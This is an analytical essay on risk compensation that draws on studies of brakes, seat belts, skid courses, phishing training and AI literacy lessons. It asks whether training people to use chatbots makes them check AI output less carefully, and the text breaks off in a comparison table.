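Offsets above 1 may also occur. Evans describes a five-year study in which Herms compared 400 painted crosswalks with 400 unpainted ones. Cars hit 177 people in the painted crosswalks and 31 in the unpainted ones. Even after accounting for the greater number of people using the painted crosswalks, their users were about twice as likely to be hit. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful. If cities had painted the more dangerous crossings, that could also explain some of the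 difference.

### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. A German forecast based on earlier crashes suggested that fitting them to every car could reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested this in Munich by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cabs with or without the brakes. Random assignment avoids the problem that people who choose to buy a safety feature may differ from people who don't.

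The cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took sharper turns, stayed in their lanes less consistently and more often forced someone to act quickly to avoid a collision. Records from a further year again showed no difference in the overall accident rate, but the cabs with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

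The offset was about 1 when measured in accidents. Evans thinks it was smaller when measured in harm, because the accidents the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented. But Vrolix reports that the further year's records showed no difference in severity either, which does not support Evans's view. Still, this is the strongest evidence in the road literature that people can use up a real safety gain.

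Ordinary drivers may respond less. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) measured the speed of passing cars in Ohio with a laser gun and used license plates to identify those with anti-lock brakes. Those cars were a little faster at every site, but not significantly so, and the researchers concluded that drivers were not compensating. That goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because drivers can also take risks in other ways, such as following more closely. In Oslo, taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car ahead by 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without.

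Drivers are unlikely to change how they drive because of brakes they don't know they have. In a telephone survey for the same US research programme, many people did not know what anti-lock brakes did, or even whether their own car had them. Taxi drivers, who brake all day, are more likely to find out. Mazzae and colleagues also describe a track experiment in which people who heard about the benefits of anti-lock brakes and practised using them then drove faster and braked later than people who had ordinary brakes and no explanation. This is the brake study most like a training course. But the people who got the explanation also had better brakes, so the experiment can't show which of the two changed their driving.

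Some of the shortfall may have causes other than drivers taking more risk. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among older men and women driving cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they knew about the system. It suggested that something about the brakes' design kept many people from benefiting, and that younger men may be better able to press the pedal hard.

### Seat belts

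Seat belts protect only people inside the car, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise. Several early studies found such a rise. After Britain made belts compulsory for drivers in 1983, Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They were cautious about the cause, because other things could have changed at the same time.

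*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) had better data. It used figures on how many people wore belts in each US state from 1983 to 1997. Nearly every state passed a belt law in those years, but at different times. People may buckle up because driving is dangerous where they live. This could explain why deaths, both inside and outside cars, were higher in states where more people wore belts, a pattern that would otherwise support Peltzman. Cohen and Einav therefore followed each state over time and used only the changes in belt wearing that came from the laws.

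The result then looked quite different. Belts reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them. The second estimate is not very precise. Based on its standard error, a 10% rise in belt use could be associated with anything from about 3% fewer deaths outside cars to 2% more.

Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government expected 5,536. Taken at face value, the gap implies that riskier driving would offset 46% to 73% of the expected savings. But pedestrian deaths did not clearly rise, so careless driving is a poor explanation for the gap. The government's figure may have been too high, for example because cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law and would have had fewer crashes anyway.

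*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with another 22 years of data. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%. Most estimates again showed no effect on deaths outside cars. But three of the four estimates that gave more weight to states with larger populations linked a move to stricter enforcement with more deaths outside cars, as risk compensation would predict.

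A small offset is therefore still possible, but a complete one is not plausible. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 35,000 people inside cars and 5,000 outside them died each year. A 5% fall in deaths inside cars would save 1,750 lives, and deaths outside cars would have to rise by 35% to cancel that. Even the British increases were less than half that size.

Researchers have also watched how people drive with and without seat belts. In a go-kart experiment by Streff and Geller, people who first drove unbelted sped up after putting on a belt. Janssen found that people who normally refused to wear belts also drove faster on Dutch motorways when belted, and followed other cars more closely. One of the go-kart researchers, writing in ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, is convinced that risk compensation is real but does not think it cancels the benefit of protection.

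Researchers used a seat belt law in Newfoundland to study ordinary drivers. Belt use there rose from 16% to 77%, while it hardly changed in Nova Scotia, which had no belt law. The researchers compared speed, following distance, left turns in front of traffic and stopping at amber lights. The only difference was that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways. Evans suggests that fastening a belt may remind people that they could crash. The Dutch drivers who sped up were committed non-wearers, so their response may be weak evidence of how other drivers react.

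### Helmets, HIV and face masks

Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011) had people cycle with and without a helmet. Those who usually wore one rode more slowly without it, but those who usually didn't rode at the same speed either way. So people may become more careful when they lose familiar protection without becoming less careful when they gain new protection. This matters for policy because helmet campaigns mostly put helmets on people who don't usually wear them. A Spanish analysis of accidents from 1990 to 1999 found no strong evidence of risk compensation among helmet wearers but could not rule it out. Some studies of skiers find that people in helmets ski faster, while others find no extra risk-taking.

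Other people may also take less care around someone who seems protected. In England, Walker measured the gap that about 2,500 vehicles left when overtaking a cyclist, and it was 8.5 centimetres smaller when the cyclist wore a helmet. Olivier later argued that the difference did not affect safety because drivers still left more than a metre, but Walker disagreed. Similarly, a manager might stop rereading the purchasing employee's recommendations because the employee has a certificate in AI.

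Medical researchers have also worried that men might stop using condoms after circumcision, because it lowers their risk of getting HIV. But across 15 studies of men who have sex with men, circumcised men were no more likely to skip condoms or have several partners. The evidence on HIV prevention as a whole is mixed, and some researchers believe that condoms encourage riskier sex. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some officials feared that face masks would make people neglect other precautions. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau argued in 2020 that the evidence did not support this, and that such fears could delay measures that work.

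### Cars that do part of the driving

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, is more like an AI assistant than a seat belt is, because it does part of a task and a person has to notice when it fails. In a simulator experiment by Nilsson, which Vrolix reviews, drivers came upon a stationary queue that the system could not detect. Those using cruise control knew about the system's limits, but they reacted too late and hit the queue more often than those driving unaided. An employee who has learned that chatbots make up figures may likewise fail to notice a made-up delivery cost that looks normal.

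Drivers in these experiments did not always choose to take more risk. In a study by Stanton and colleagues, people drove no faster and no closer to the car ahead with cruise control, yet four of the twelve drivers hit that car when the system failed. Rudin-Brown and Parker asked 18 drivers on a test track to press the brake whenever the car ahead showed its brake lights. They responded in time about a third less often with cruise control on. Both studies were small, but they point more to automation complacency, where drivers' attention drifts and they may not know it, than to a deliberate trade of safety for speed.

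Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, acts only when a crash is close, so a driver can go for months without noticing it and has little reason to change her habits. UDV, the accident research body of Germany's insurers, cites US studies from 2020, 2021 and 2025 in which cars with the system had considerably fewer insurance losses across all the manufacturers studied. Those figures come from real traffic, so they already reflect any riskier driving the system led to.

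### When people give back a safety gain

The injury researcher James Hedlund reviewed this evidence in a lecture in 2000 and proposed four conditions that make risk compensation likely. People must notice the safety measure. It must affect them, by changing how the task feels or how much danger they perceive. They must have a motive to take more risk and be free to do so.

Munich's taxi drivers met all four conditions. They could feel the brakes work, the cab handled better, faster trips left time for more fares, and nobody was there to make them drive carefully. Drivers who wear seat belts meet most of the conditions too, yet they seem to lose little of the safety gain by taking more risk. Hedlund's list is therefore more useful for ruling out risk compensation than for predicting its size. Bjoernskau likewise says in *Hypotheses on risk compensation* that a motive is necessary but not sufficient.

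Feedback may explain much of the difference in how drivers respond to seat belts and brakes. Lund and O'Neill, whom Vrolix cites, argued that people respond more to measures that prevent accidents than to those that only reduce injuries. Drivers notice better brakes in everyday driving, but they get no feedback on how well a seat belt protects them until they crash.

The employee will notice that she has taken a course, but whether she notices any added safety depends on what it taught. If she learned to write better prompts, she sees better reports the same afternoon, much as the taxi driver notices better brakes. If she learned to find errors, she gets little feedback, because she rarely hears about the ones she misses. Going by the road evidence, courses that teach prompting should therefore produce more risk compensation than courses that teach checking.

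AI literacy training could raise or lower a person's sense of danger. A demonstration of false citations may worry them, while an afternoon of successful prompting may reassure them. Elvik adds that people are more likely to relax after a safety measure if they had been careful because of the danger it reduces. Someone who used to check every figure because chatbots seemed mysterious could therefore become much less careful once a course makes chatbots familiar, while someone who never checked has no such caution to lose.

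She has a motive to check less, since every check she skips saves time. That motive is weaker when an error would do her serious harm, which also follows from the earlier calculation of when a check is worthwhile.

Of the four conditions, freedom varies most between workplaces. An employee comparing suppliers can skip the price lists, because nobody can tell from the finished comparison whether the employee looked at them. A newly confident pharmacist has much less freedom to skip checks in a hospital pharmacy where a second person must verify each dose before it is dispensed. All four conditions can hold in ordinary office work, but an employer can remove at least the last one without changing the course.

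### How an AI course differs from a belt or a brake

A seat belt holds a careless driver as firmly as a careful one, but the employee's course protects her only when she uses what she learned. The offset therefore means something different here, because a course has no benefit if behaviour stays exactly the same. The closest equivalent to the engineers' forecast is the number of extra errors she would catch if she checked as often as before, but with her new skill.

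Suppose 10 of every 100 reports contain an error. Before the course, she checks 50 of the 100 at random and finds 60% of the errors in those, so she catches 3 on average. The course raises the share she finds to 80%. She would catch 4 if she still checked 50 reports, so the expected benefit is one more error caught. If she cuts back to 40 reports, she catches 3.2 and the offset is 0.8. If she cuts back to 30, she catches 2.4, fewer than before the course, and the offset is 1.6.

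Checking a quarter fewer reports would cancel the whole gain. Drivers would have to change their behavior far more to cancel the benefit of a seat belt, which still works when they speed. The small offsets found for seat belts are therefore only limited reassurance about AI courses. Skid-control courses for drivers are a closer comparison because, like AI courses, they work only through what people do afterwards.

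AI errors also often harm someone other than the user. A driver who speeds because she feels protected could still be hurt in a crash, which limits how much risk she will take. An employee who passes on a wrong delivery cost may lose nothing if another department pays the bill, and a patient who reads a false statement in an AI-written leaflet never had a chance to check it. Peltzman feared that better-protected drivers would endanger pedestrians. Cohen and Einav could test that because the government counts pedestrian deaths, but few employers count the AI errors that reach their customers.

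## Can a safety course make people less safe?

Researchers have tested courses that teach drivers to control a skid and office workers to spot fraudulent email. Most of the courses did little good. After a few of them, people had more accidents, or fell for more fraud, than people who had not taken the course.

A safety course can fail in three ways. It may teach nothing that people use later. It may raise their confidence more than their skill, so they take on situations they can't handle. Or it may increase their exposure by leading them to do more of the risky activity. A better driver who drives twice as far can have more accidents than before. Each failure needs a different remedy, but accident figures alone rarely show which one happened.

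### Skid courses and confidence

Norway used to train new drivers in two phases, each with a course on night driving and another on slippery roads. *Phase 2 in the Driver Education* (Glad, 1988) measured how these courses affected accident risk. The courses in the basic phase made no difference. In the second phase, the night-driving course lowered the risk for a couple of years, while the slippery-road course raised it. Both effects appeared only among men.

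The reason may be what drivers experience in each course. On a slippery practice track they can repeat a manoeuvre until it works, whereas a drive in the dark mainly shows them how little they can see. This is a guess, because accident figures don't record what the drivers believed. Norway has since removed the second phase. TØI, the country's transport research institute, later evaluated other changes to driver training but not how this one affected accidents.

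Christensen and Glad (1996) found that drivers of heavy vehicles who had taken a slippery-road course had a significantly higher accident risk than those who had not. The trained drivers might have been worse drivers to begin with, which should also have given them more accidents on dry roads. Christensen and Glad therefore compared each group's risk on slippery roads with its risk on dry ones. They also ran a regression, a statistical model of who has accidents. Both methods pointed to a higher risk after the course, but neither increase was statistically significant.

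Finland made a skid course compulsory for learners in 1990. Researchers sent questionnaires to 41,000 new drivers, half licensed in 1989 without the course and half in 1990 with it. About three quarters replied. The course had no effect on slippery-road accidents for men or women. But in a smaller survey of 1,300 drivers, those who had taken the course were more confident in their skills and less afraid of slippery roads.

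The Finnish researchers argued that confidence does not necessarily make a driver less safe, because what matters is how she uses her skill. Their results are consistent with this. The course may have improved skill enough to offset any extra risks, or the added confidence may have done no measurable harm. But drivers licensed in different years also drove through different winters, which could have hidden a small effect in either direction.

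It is easier to see where the confidence comes from. Learners in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden finished their skid courses believing that handling the car was as important as anticipating danger. Their instructors thought anticipation mattered more, and the courses existed mainly to teach it. But the courses widely used handling exercises, and learners seem to have judged what was important by what they practised. An AI course could make the same mistake if it aimed to teach critical evaluation but only gave learners exercises on prompts.

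A Swedish experiment by Gregersen tested whether a different lesson could avoid this. It randomly divided 53 learner drivers into two groups and gave each a 30-minute session in a car that simulated a slippery road. The first group practised emergency braking and swerving until they were as good at it as possible. The second learned that their ability to do these things was limited and unpredictable. A week later, everyone estimated their skill and then took a driving test. The first group rated themselves higher than the second but drove no better.

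This experiment is the cleanest evidence that a course can produce false confidence, because it measured the learners' skill and their opinion of that skill in the same test. But with only about 26 people in each group, it could easily have missed a modest difference in skill, and it didn't follow the learners onto real roads. Both groups had some training, so it also can't show how either would compare with people who had none.

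### When training leads to more driving

School driving lessons are the clearest case of a course that increases exposure to risk. *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (Roberts and Kwan, 2001) reviewed three randomised trials with 17,965 students. In the New Zealand trial, young men who took a driving course got their licences after 111 days, compared with 300 days for those who learned on their own. Young women took 105 days with the course and 415 without it. About 16% of the trained students and 14.5% of the others had a crash, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

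*Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training* (Farmer and Wells, 2015) describes how the interpretation of the largest trial, in the US, changed. At first, the course appeared to work, because trained students had fewer crashes per licensed driver in their first six months on the road. Later analysts noticed that trained students had also got their licences sooner, which increased their exposure to crashes. Allowing for this, they concluded that a student who took the course was more likely to crash. Roberts and Kwan put the likelihood at 27.5% for students who took the course and 26.7% for those who didn't, a difference small enough to be compatible with no effect.

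Exposure can also fall. In a British trial, trained students had fewer crashes per person but no fewer per mile, so the benefit must have come from driving less. Counting crashes per person and per mile separates the two effects:

crashes per person = miles driven per person × crashes per mile

For the purchasing employee, the corresponding sum is

errors that get through = AI reports × share with a serious error × share of those errors she misses

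Suppose a chatbot writes 20 of an employee's reports a month before she takes an AI literacy course. One in ten contains a serious error and she misses 40% of those, so 0.8 errors a month get through. After the course she misses only 30%, but she now likes the chatbot so much that she has it write 40 reports a month, and 1.2 errors get through. She used to write the extra 20 reports herself. If fewer than one in 50 of those contained a serious error that got through, the course has made her firm's reports less accurate. A test that gave her the same 20 reports before and after the course would measure only her improvement at catching errors.

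Employers can also expose people to more risk by rewarding them for taking a course. Some places let young drivers who complete driver education leave the restricted stage of their licence early, and Farmer and Wells cite research in which this raised crash rates. A firm that lets employees with an AI certificate send out AI-written work without a second reader would similarly be removing a safeguard because they had taken a course.

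### Courses that change very little

Dramatic failures are unusual. *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker, Roberts and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 24 randomised trials of courses for licensed drivers, which ranged from a letter or manual in the post to several sessions with an instructor. In the 15 trials that counted crashes, education lowered the chance of a crash by an estimated 2%, with a plausible range from a 4% fall to a 1% rise. That rules out a large average benefit or harm. In the four trials that counted injury crashes, they were 12% more common after education, but the plausible range, from 12% fewer to 41% more, is too wide to show whether education raised or lowered them.

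The trials were of poor quality, and only one clearly prevented the organisers from influencing who got the course. All but one took place in the US, and 20 of the 24 tested remedial courses for people with bad driving records. Only two trials reported crash figures for ordinary drivers, and they also found almost no difference. The drug company AstraZeneca had asked for the review to find out whether its courses for sales staff worked. Ker and colleagues advised the company to cut unnecessary car journeys, which directly reduces exposure to risk on the road.

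One reason for such results is that people may forget skills they rarely use. A driver who learned in October how to correct a skid may not need to do it until two winters later, but she still has the confidence she gained from the course whenever she decides whether to drive on an icy morning.

Farmer and Wells tested a newer kind of skid course, in which teenagers lost control of a car at 10 to 20 miles an hour in an empty car park. The instructors taught them to avoid skids by slowing down and steering smoothly, rather than to recover from them. A random half of 2,976 students from a Maryland driving school were offered a free place, and only 16% of those accepted. Over the next two years or so, police recorded 8.7 crashes per 100,000 days among students who were offered a place and 8.6 among those who weren't.

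In a less careful study, the same figures could have made the course look effective. Students who took it had 6.7 crashes per 100,000 days, about a quarter fewer than the 9.1 among those who turned it down. But the lower rate rests on only 12 crashes, and students who gave up an afternoon for a safety course may have been more careful to begin with. Anyone who compares employees who chose an AI course with colleagues who didn't will face the same problem. Farmer and Wells also estimated the effect of completing the course, but with so few participants the true effect could be anything from 85% fewer crashes to more than seven times as many.

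### Phishing drills

Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful file or giving away a password. Spotting them is more like spotting AI errors than driving is, because the person has to find a few bad items among many good ones that look much the same. Many employers test their staff with fake phishing emails. Anyone who falls for one is taken to a page that explains the trick, a method known as embedded training.

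*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied this method in a company with more than 56,000 employees. Over 15 months, the company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen people. Half of them got the training page whenever they fell for one, and the other half got no training. The page pointed out the clues the person had missed and offered a video and quizzes, but nobody had to read it.

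| | With training page | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on fake phishing emails | 3,593 | 3,087 |
| Dangerous actions, such as entering a password | 2,730 | 2,155 |
| People who clicked at least twice | 801 | 647 |

Dangerous actions were 27% more common in the group with the training page. They occurred with about 4.6% of emails instead of 3.7%, a difference of about 0.9 percentage points. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

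Lain and colleagues suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. They sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants, but only 151 completed it, and fewer still remembered the page. Of those who remembered it, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have felt safe because they thought the company had just stopped a real attack, and others because they had learned that an email which looks like phishing is often a harmless drill. The company did not check whether the passwords people entered were real, so some of the "dangerous actions" may have come from employees who had recognized the test.

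If this explanation is right, the employees mainly overrated the protection around them, whereas Gregersen's learner drivers overrated their own skill. An AI course could have the same effect on employees. When an employer trains everyone to use a chatbot, the purchasing employee may reasonably infer that somebody has checked it and found it safe.

A later trial at a Californian hospital system had a slightly better result. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, followed 19,789 employees through eight months of fake phishing emails. Four groups got different kinds of training after a failure, and a fifth saw only an error page. On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about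 a change in holiday policy. Trained employees did hardly any better on the holiday message than untrained ones.

All the hospital's employees also had to take a yearly online course on computer security. People who had finished it within the past month fell for the emails about as often as people who had last finished it more than a year before. There was no untrained group, so this comparison would not show any benefit that never faded. That probably didn't matter much, because in earlier studies the gains from such lessons disappeared within about five months.

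Over half of the embedded training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people finished only 24% of them. Ho and colleagues think this helps explain why older studies were much more positive. Those studies often used laboratory volunteers, who might spend 15 minutes on the material because that was what they had come to do.

How people engaged with the lesson may also have mattered. Among employees assigned interactive lessons, in which they answered questions about an email, those who had finished one had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who had not. Finishing a static page brought no such benefit, and each additional static page finished was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. Diligent people may both finish lessons and avoid phishing, but Ho and colleagues point out that diligence should then have helped people with static pages too. That argument is good but not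 decisive, because fewer people finished the interactive lessons, and those who did may have been unusually diligent.

In a later study by Lain and colleagues, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), embedded training did bring small improvements. But Ho and colleagues note that it worked no better than an email that only warned people of consequences if they failed again, so the training may have helped by reminding people that phishing exists. In the same study, susceptibility had more to do with inattention than ignorance, and making the most susceptible employees take training did not help. This supports the view that busy people miss errors they would recognise if they looked.

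None of these training comparisons shows whether employees became better at telling fraudulent emails from real ones. The researchers counted the fake emails that fooled people, but did not compare how often trained and untrained people rejected genuine messages. Like Ruth's course, a reminder could therefore have made people more suspicious of all emails without making them better at telling the two kinds apart. False alarms were common in the first company study, where 3,531 of the 7,191 emails that employees reported from outside the drill were harmless. The company could handle this many reports because software sorted most of them, leaving its IT staff about 1.5 a day.

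In that company, a warning above the email worked much better than training. People who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, while an equally large group that saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times, or 64% fewer. A longer warning that listed reasons for suspicion was not significantly better. The comparison favors the warnings, though, because they appeared only on the fake phishing emails. Employees could have learned that a warning always meant phishing, and they never had to decide whether to ignore one on a genuine email.

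### Telling the failures apart

To know why a course failed, researchers need to measure skill, confidence and exposure to risk as well as accidents, because each cause of failure would produce a different pattern in those measures.

| How the course fails | Skill | Confidence | Exposure | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It teaches nothing that lasts | Same | Same | Same | The yearly course in Ho and colleagues |
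| It raises confidence more than skill | Same or better | Higher | Same | Gregersen's experiment |
| It raises exposure | Same or better | Same or higher | Higher | The driving lessons in Roberts and Kwan |

Other studies are harder to classify. The Finnish course raised confidence without changing accidents, so it shows the first half of the second failure but not the harm. Norway's slippery-road course shows the harm, and overconfidence is the usual explanation, but its graduates might also have driven more often in bad weather. The small average effect in Ker and colleagues' review could mean that the courses taught nothing, or that they raised both skill and confidence and the effects on safety cancelled out. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Farmer and Wells cite a review of eight studies of advanced driving courses in which people handled their cars better afterwards but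 crashed just as often.

How to repair a course depends on why it failed. Making the hospital's employees finish their lessons might help if the problem was that they had closed the page. More lessons would make things worse for a driver whose lessons had made her overconfident. Neither better content nor more attention would have solved the problem in New Zealand, where the course got students the licence they wanted.

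### Courses that did not backfire

The courses without signs of harm tended to show people the limits of their skills. Gregersen's second group learned that their braking was unreliable and did not come to overestimate it. The Maryland teenagers learned how easily they could lose control, and had no more crashes than the comparison group. Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg (2008) tested a Norwegian anti-skid course that adapted its teaching to four types of driver, from sensation seekers to safety seekers. The course raised neither confidence nor accidents, although a study of 169 students could reveal only a very large effect on accidents. People can also practice on AI failures, since a teacher can collect a chatbot's mistakes in advance.

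But a safety course should do more than avoid harm, and evidence that courses reduce accidents is much rarer. Norway's night-driving course is one example. In Denmark, accidents among new drivers also fell after the country changed its driver education. The drop was mostly in their first year of driving, and in collisions with other vehicles and accidents while manoeuvring. Single-vehicle accidents did not fall. Researchers compared drivers who had trained before and after the change, so other changes on Danish roads could have contributed.

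*Optimism Bias*, a review of ways to stop drivers from overrating themselves, calls lessons like the one for Gregersen's second group "insight-based". It describes them as the most promising approach but calls the evidence limited and conflicting. It also discusses a simpler method, telling drivers that someone will test their skill after they have rated it. Drivers who expect a test give themselves lower ratings, but they may not drive any more slowly on ice.

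## Do AI literacy lessons sharpen judgement or only add suspicion?

Researchers can test an AI literacy lesson quickly by teaching it to one group but not another, giving both groups a task with an AI system that is sometimes wrong, and counting how many right and wrong outputs each group accepts. A lesson that sharpens judgement should lead people to reject more of the wrong outputs, while one that only adds suspicion should lead them to reject more of the right ones too.

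The earliest tests looked promising. In 2021, Chiang and Yin gave people a short text explaining that machine learning models can do worse on data unlike the data they learned from. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, report that this text significantly reduced overreliance. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, then tested lessons in machine learning instead of a single warning. Morrill and Noetel (2023) wrote an AI literacy text that took five minutes to read. Puppart and Aru report that it reduced both overreliance and underreliance, which suspicion alone can't explain.

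However, people in these early experiments used simulated AI systems, and they may trust a chatbot differently. Later researchers also tried lessons that involve more than reading. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had people practise debugging an AI system. They hoped this would help people rely on the system more appropriately, but ended up looking for reasons why people relied on it inappropriately.

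### A four-minute text in Estonia

Puppart and Aru wrote a text about ChatGPT and tested it on final-year students at Estonian schools. They randomly assigned students to read either the full text or only its opening. The 19 students who read the full text took 4.3 minutes on average. It covered how ChatGPT predicts one word after another, how to write a good prompt and how ChatGPT fails, with screenshots of real mistakes. Another 17 students read only the opening, about what ChatGPT is and what it does well.

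Everyone then worked through eight maths puzzles meant for pupils several years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, and four of the eight answers were wrong. The students could either use ChatGPT's answer or reject it and pick another from a list of four.

Students who had read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the group without the lesson, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%. That difference was statistically significant (p = .025, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 40). Overall, 57% of their decisions were correct, compared with 63% in the other group.

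Puppart and Aru did not calculate d′, but their group averages give rough values of 0.73 without the lesson and 0.37 with it. The threshold falls from 0.51 to 0.15. So students who had the lesson needed less doubt to reject an answer and, if anything, were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the sample is tiny. Even if all 288 decisions were independent, the lesson's true effect on d′ could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 1.0 to a rise of about 0.25. The drop in the threshold is a little more certain, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.66.

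Extra suspicion does not fully explain the result. If the text had lowered only the students' threshold for rejecting an answer, students who rejected 36.8% of the right answers should have rejected about 65% of the wrong ones. They rejected 51%. Puppart and Aru make a similar point without the formula. If the students had turned against the AI altogether after seeing its flaws, as people may do, they should also have accepted clearly fewer wrong answers.

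Chance could account for the shortfall, or the text may have given students reasons to doubt ChatGPT without helping them find its mistakes. The results across both groups fit the second explanation. Students rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then chose the right one only 22 times, compared with about 17 if they had picked at random from the four options. In a puzzle about two clocks, 18 students rejected ChatGPT's answer, but only one of them found the correct time. Many students probably rejected an answer because it felt wrong, without knowing what was wrong with it.

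The lesson did not make students slow down either, as both groups took about the same time to decide. Students who took longer over the wrong answers accepted fewer of them, and the same was true of the right answers. Some may have spent the extra time worrying about the answer rather than checking it.

Students who had read the full text felt better informed than the other group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limits. Puppart and Aru suspect that the students already knew about those limits, in which case the lesson had no false belief to correct.

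The students read that ChatGPT can fail at simple maths and logic, the kind of problem they then faced. But the advice they got with this warning was to ask the same question several times, ask ChatGPT to explain its reasoning, and look facts up elsewhere. These steps are little help in judging a screenshot of a finished answer to a logic puzzle.

Some details of the study make its figures less certain. Three quarters of the needless rejections came from two of the four puzzles that ChatGPT had solved correctly, so other puzzles might have produced a different result. Puppart and Aru excluded five students who read the full text in under 30 seconds, but had no such rule for the shorter text. This removed the least patient readers from the lesson group only, which should have made the lesson look better than it was. Their p-value of .236 for wrong answers fits a one-sided test, which counts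 only a change in the expected direction. The usual two-sided test would give about .47, which makes the small improvement even less certain.

### Two hours in a French school

The lesson in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* was a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15. They learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, then discussed common problems in AI answers as a class. Small groups then practised on a real chatbot, each with a goal and a ready-made prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked something else if necessary.

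Two days later, 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Of these pupils, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. The workshop had not used these problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace with their own. Three of the six prompts left out information that the chatbot needed, but nobody told the pupils this.

Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. They accepted 74.4% of the good prompts, compared with 79.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If rejecting a poor prompt counts as a hit and rejecting a good one as a false alarm, these rates give a d′ of about 0.62 with the workshop and 0.38 without it. The researchers instead calculated d′ for each pupil and got averages of 0.53 and 0.28, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .150).

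The workshop pupils were also more willing to reject prompts in general, with a threshold of about 0.35 compared with 0.62. Most of the additional prompts they rejected were poor, whereas most of the additional answers the Estonian students rejected were correct.

The evidence is stronger for how pupils judged the chatbot's answers. Both groups judged answers more accurately after a good prompt than after a poor one, and this gap was significantly wider among pupils from the workshop (p = .012). The researchers take this to mean that the workshop made pupils' judgements more accurate. However, the analysis covered only cases where pupils had accepted the suggested prompt. Workshop pupils had rejected more of the poor prompts, so the two groups were judging somewhat different sets of answers.

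The largest difference was in how often pupils asked the chatbot a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt. Those from the workshop did so 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group. The Estonian students could only accept or reject an answer, but a follow-up question lets a person get more evidence before deciding. If the purchasing employee isn't sure whether a delivery cost includes tax, she can ask where the figure came from in a few seconds and then check that line of the price list. However, the main analysis counted follow-up questions only after poor prompts, so a pupil who had learned to ask one every time would look just as discerning as one who asked only when needed.

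In the workshop group, follow-up questions were associated with answers that scored about 5 points higher out of 20, but there was no such benefit in the other group. Pupils without the workshop also scored about 4 points lower when they replaced a good prompt than when they used it, while workshop pupils scored no lower when they wrote their own. So the workshop may have changed how often pupils rejected things and also made needless rejections less harmful, by helping pupils produce good replacements.

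Final scores averaged 11.4 out of 20 with the workshop and 10.3 without it, but the workshop may not have caused all of this modest gain. The researchers had to assign whole classes according to the timetable, and did not measure how good each pupil was at science beforehand. They also had to leave out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If weaker pupils were more likely to miss it, the remaining workshop group would have had a higher average even if the workshop had taught them nothing.

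Pupils' opinions of AI and their ratings of their own thinking habits predicted neither how they used the chatbot nor how well they did. A school that evaluated the workshop with a questionnaire would have missed most of its effects.

### Telling people to stay sceptical

A lesson can be as short as a sentence telling people to be careful. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such an instruction on 131 people in four experiments, two in a laboratory at Paderborn University and two online. In two experiments, people sorted geometric shapes into types, working out the rules from examples. In the other two, they judged whether images were real or AI-generated. Participants first worked alone and later with advice from what they believed was an AI. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then recovered.

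Before the second session, all participants heard that the AI was very good but could make mistakes. Half also heard that human intuition is useful for spotting errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The three best performers in each experiment won a bonus, so people had a reason to be accurate.

The extra guidance made almost no difference. People who heard it accepted 44.2% of the wrong advice, compared with 46.0% for those who didn't. They accepted 85.1% of the right advice, compared with 85.9%. The table compares these figures with those from the two school studies. Every d′ and threshold in it comes from group averages.

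| Study | Group | Wrong or poor items rejected | Right or good items rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | No lesson | 44.1% | 19.1% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
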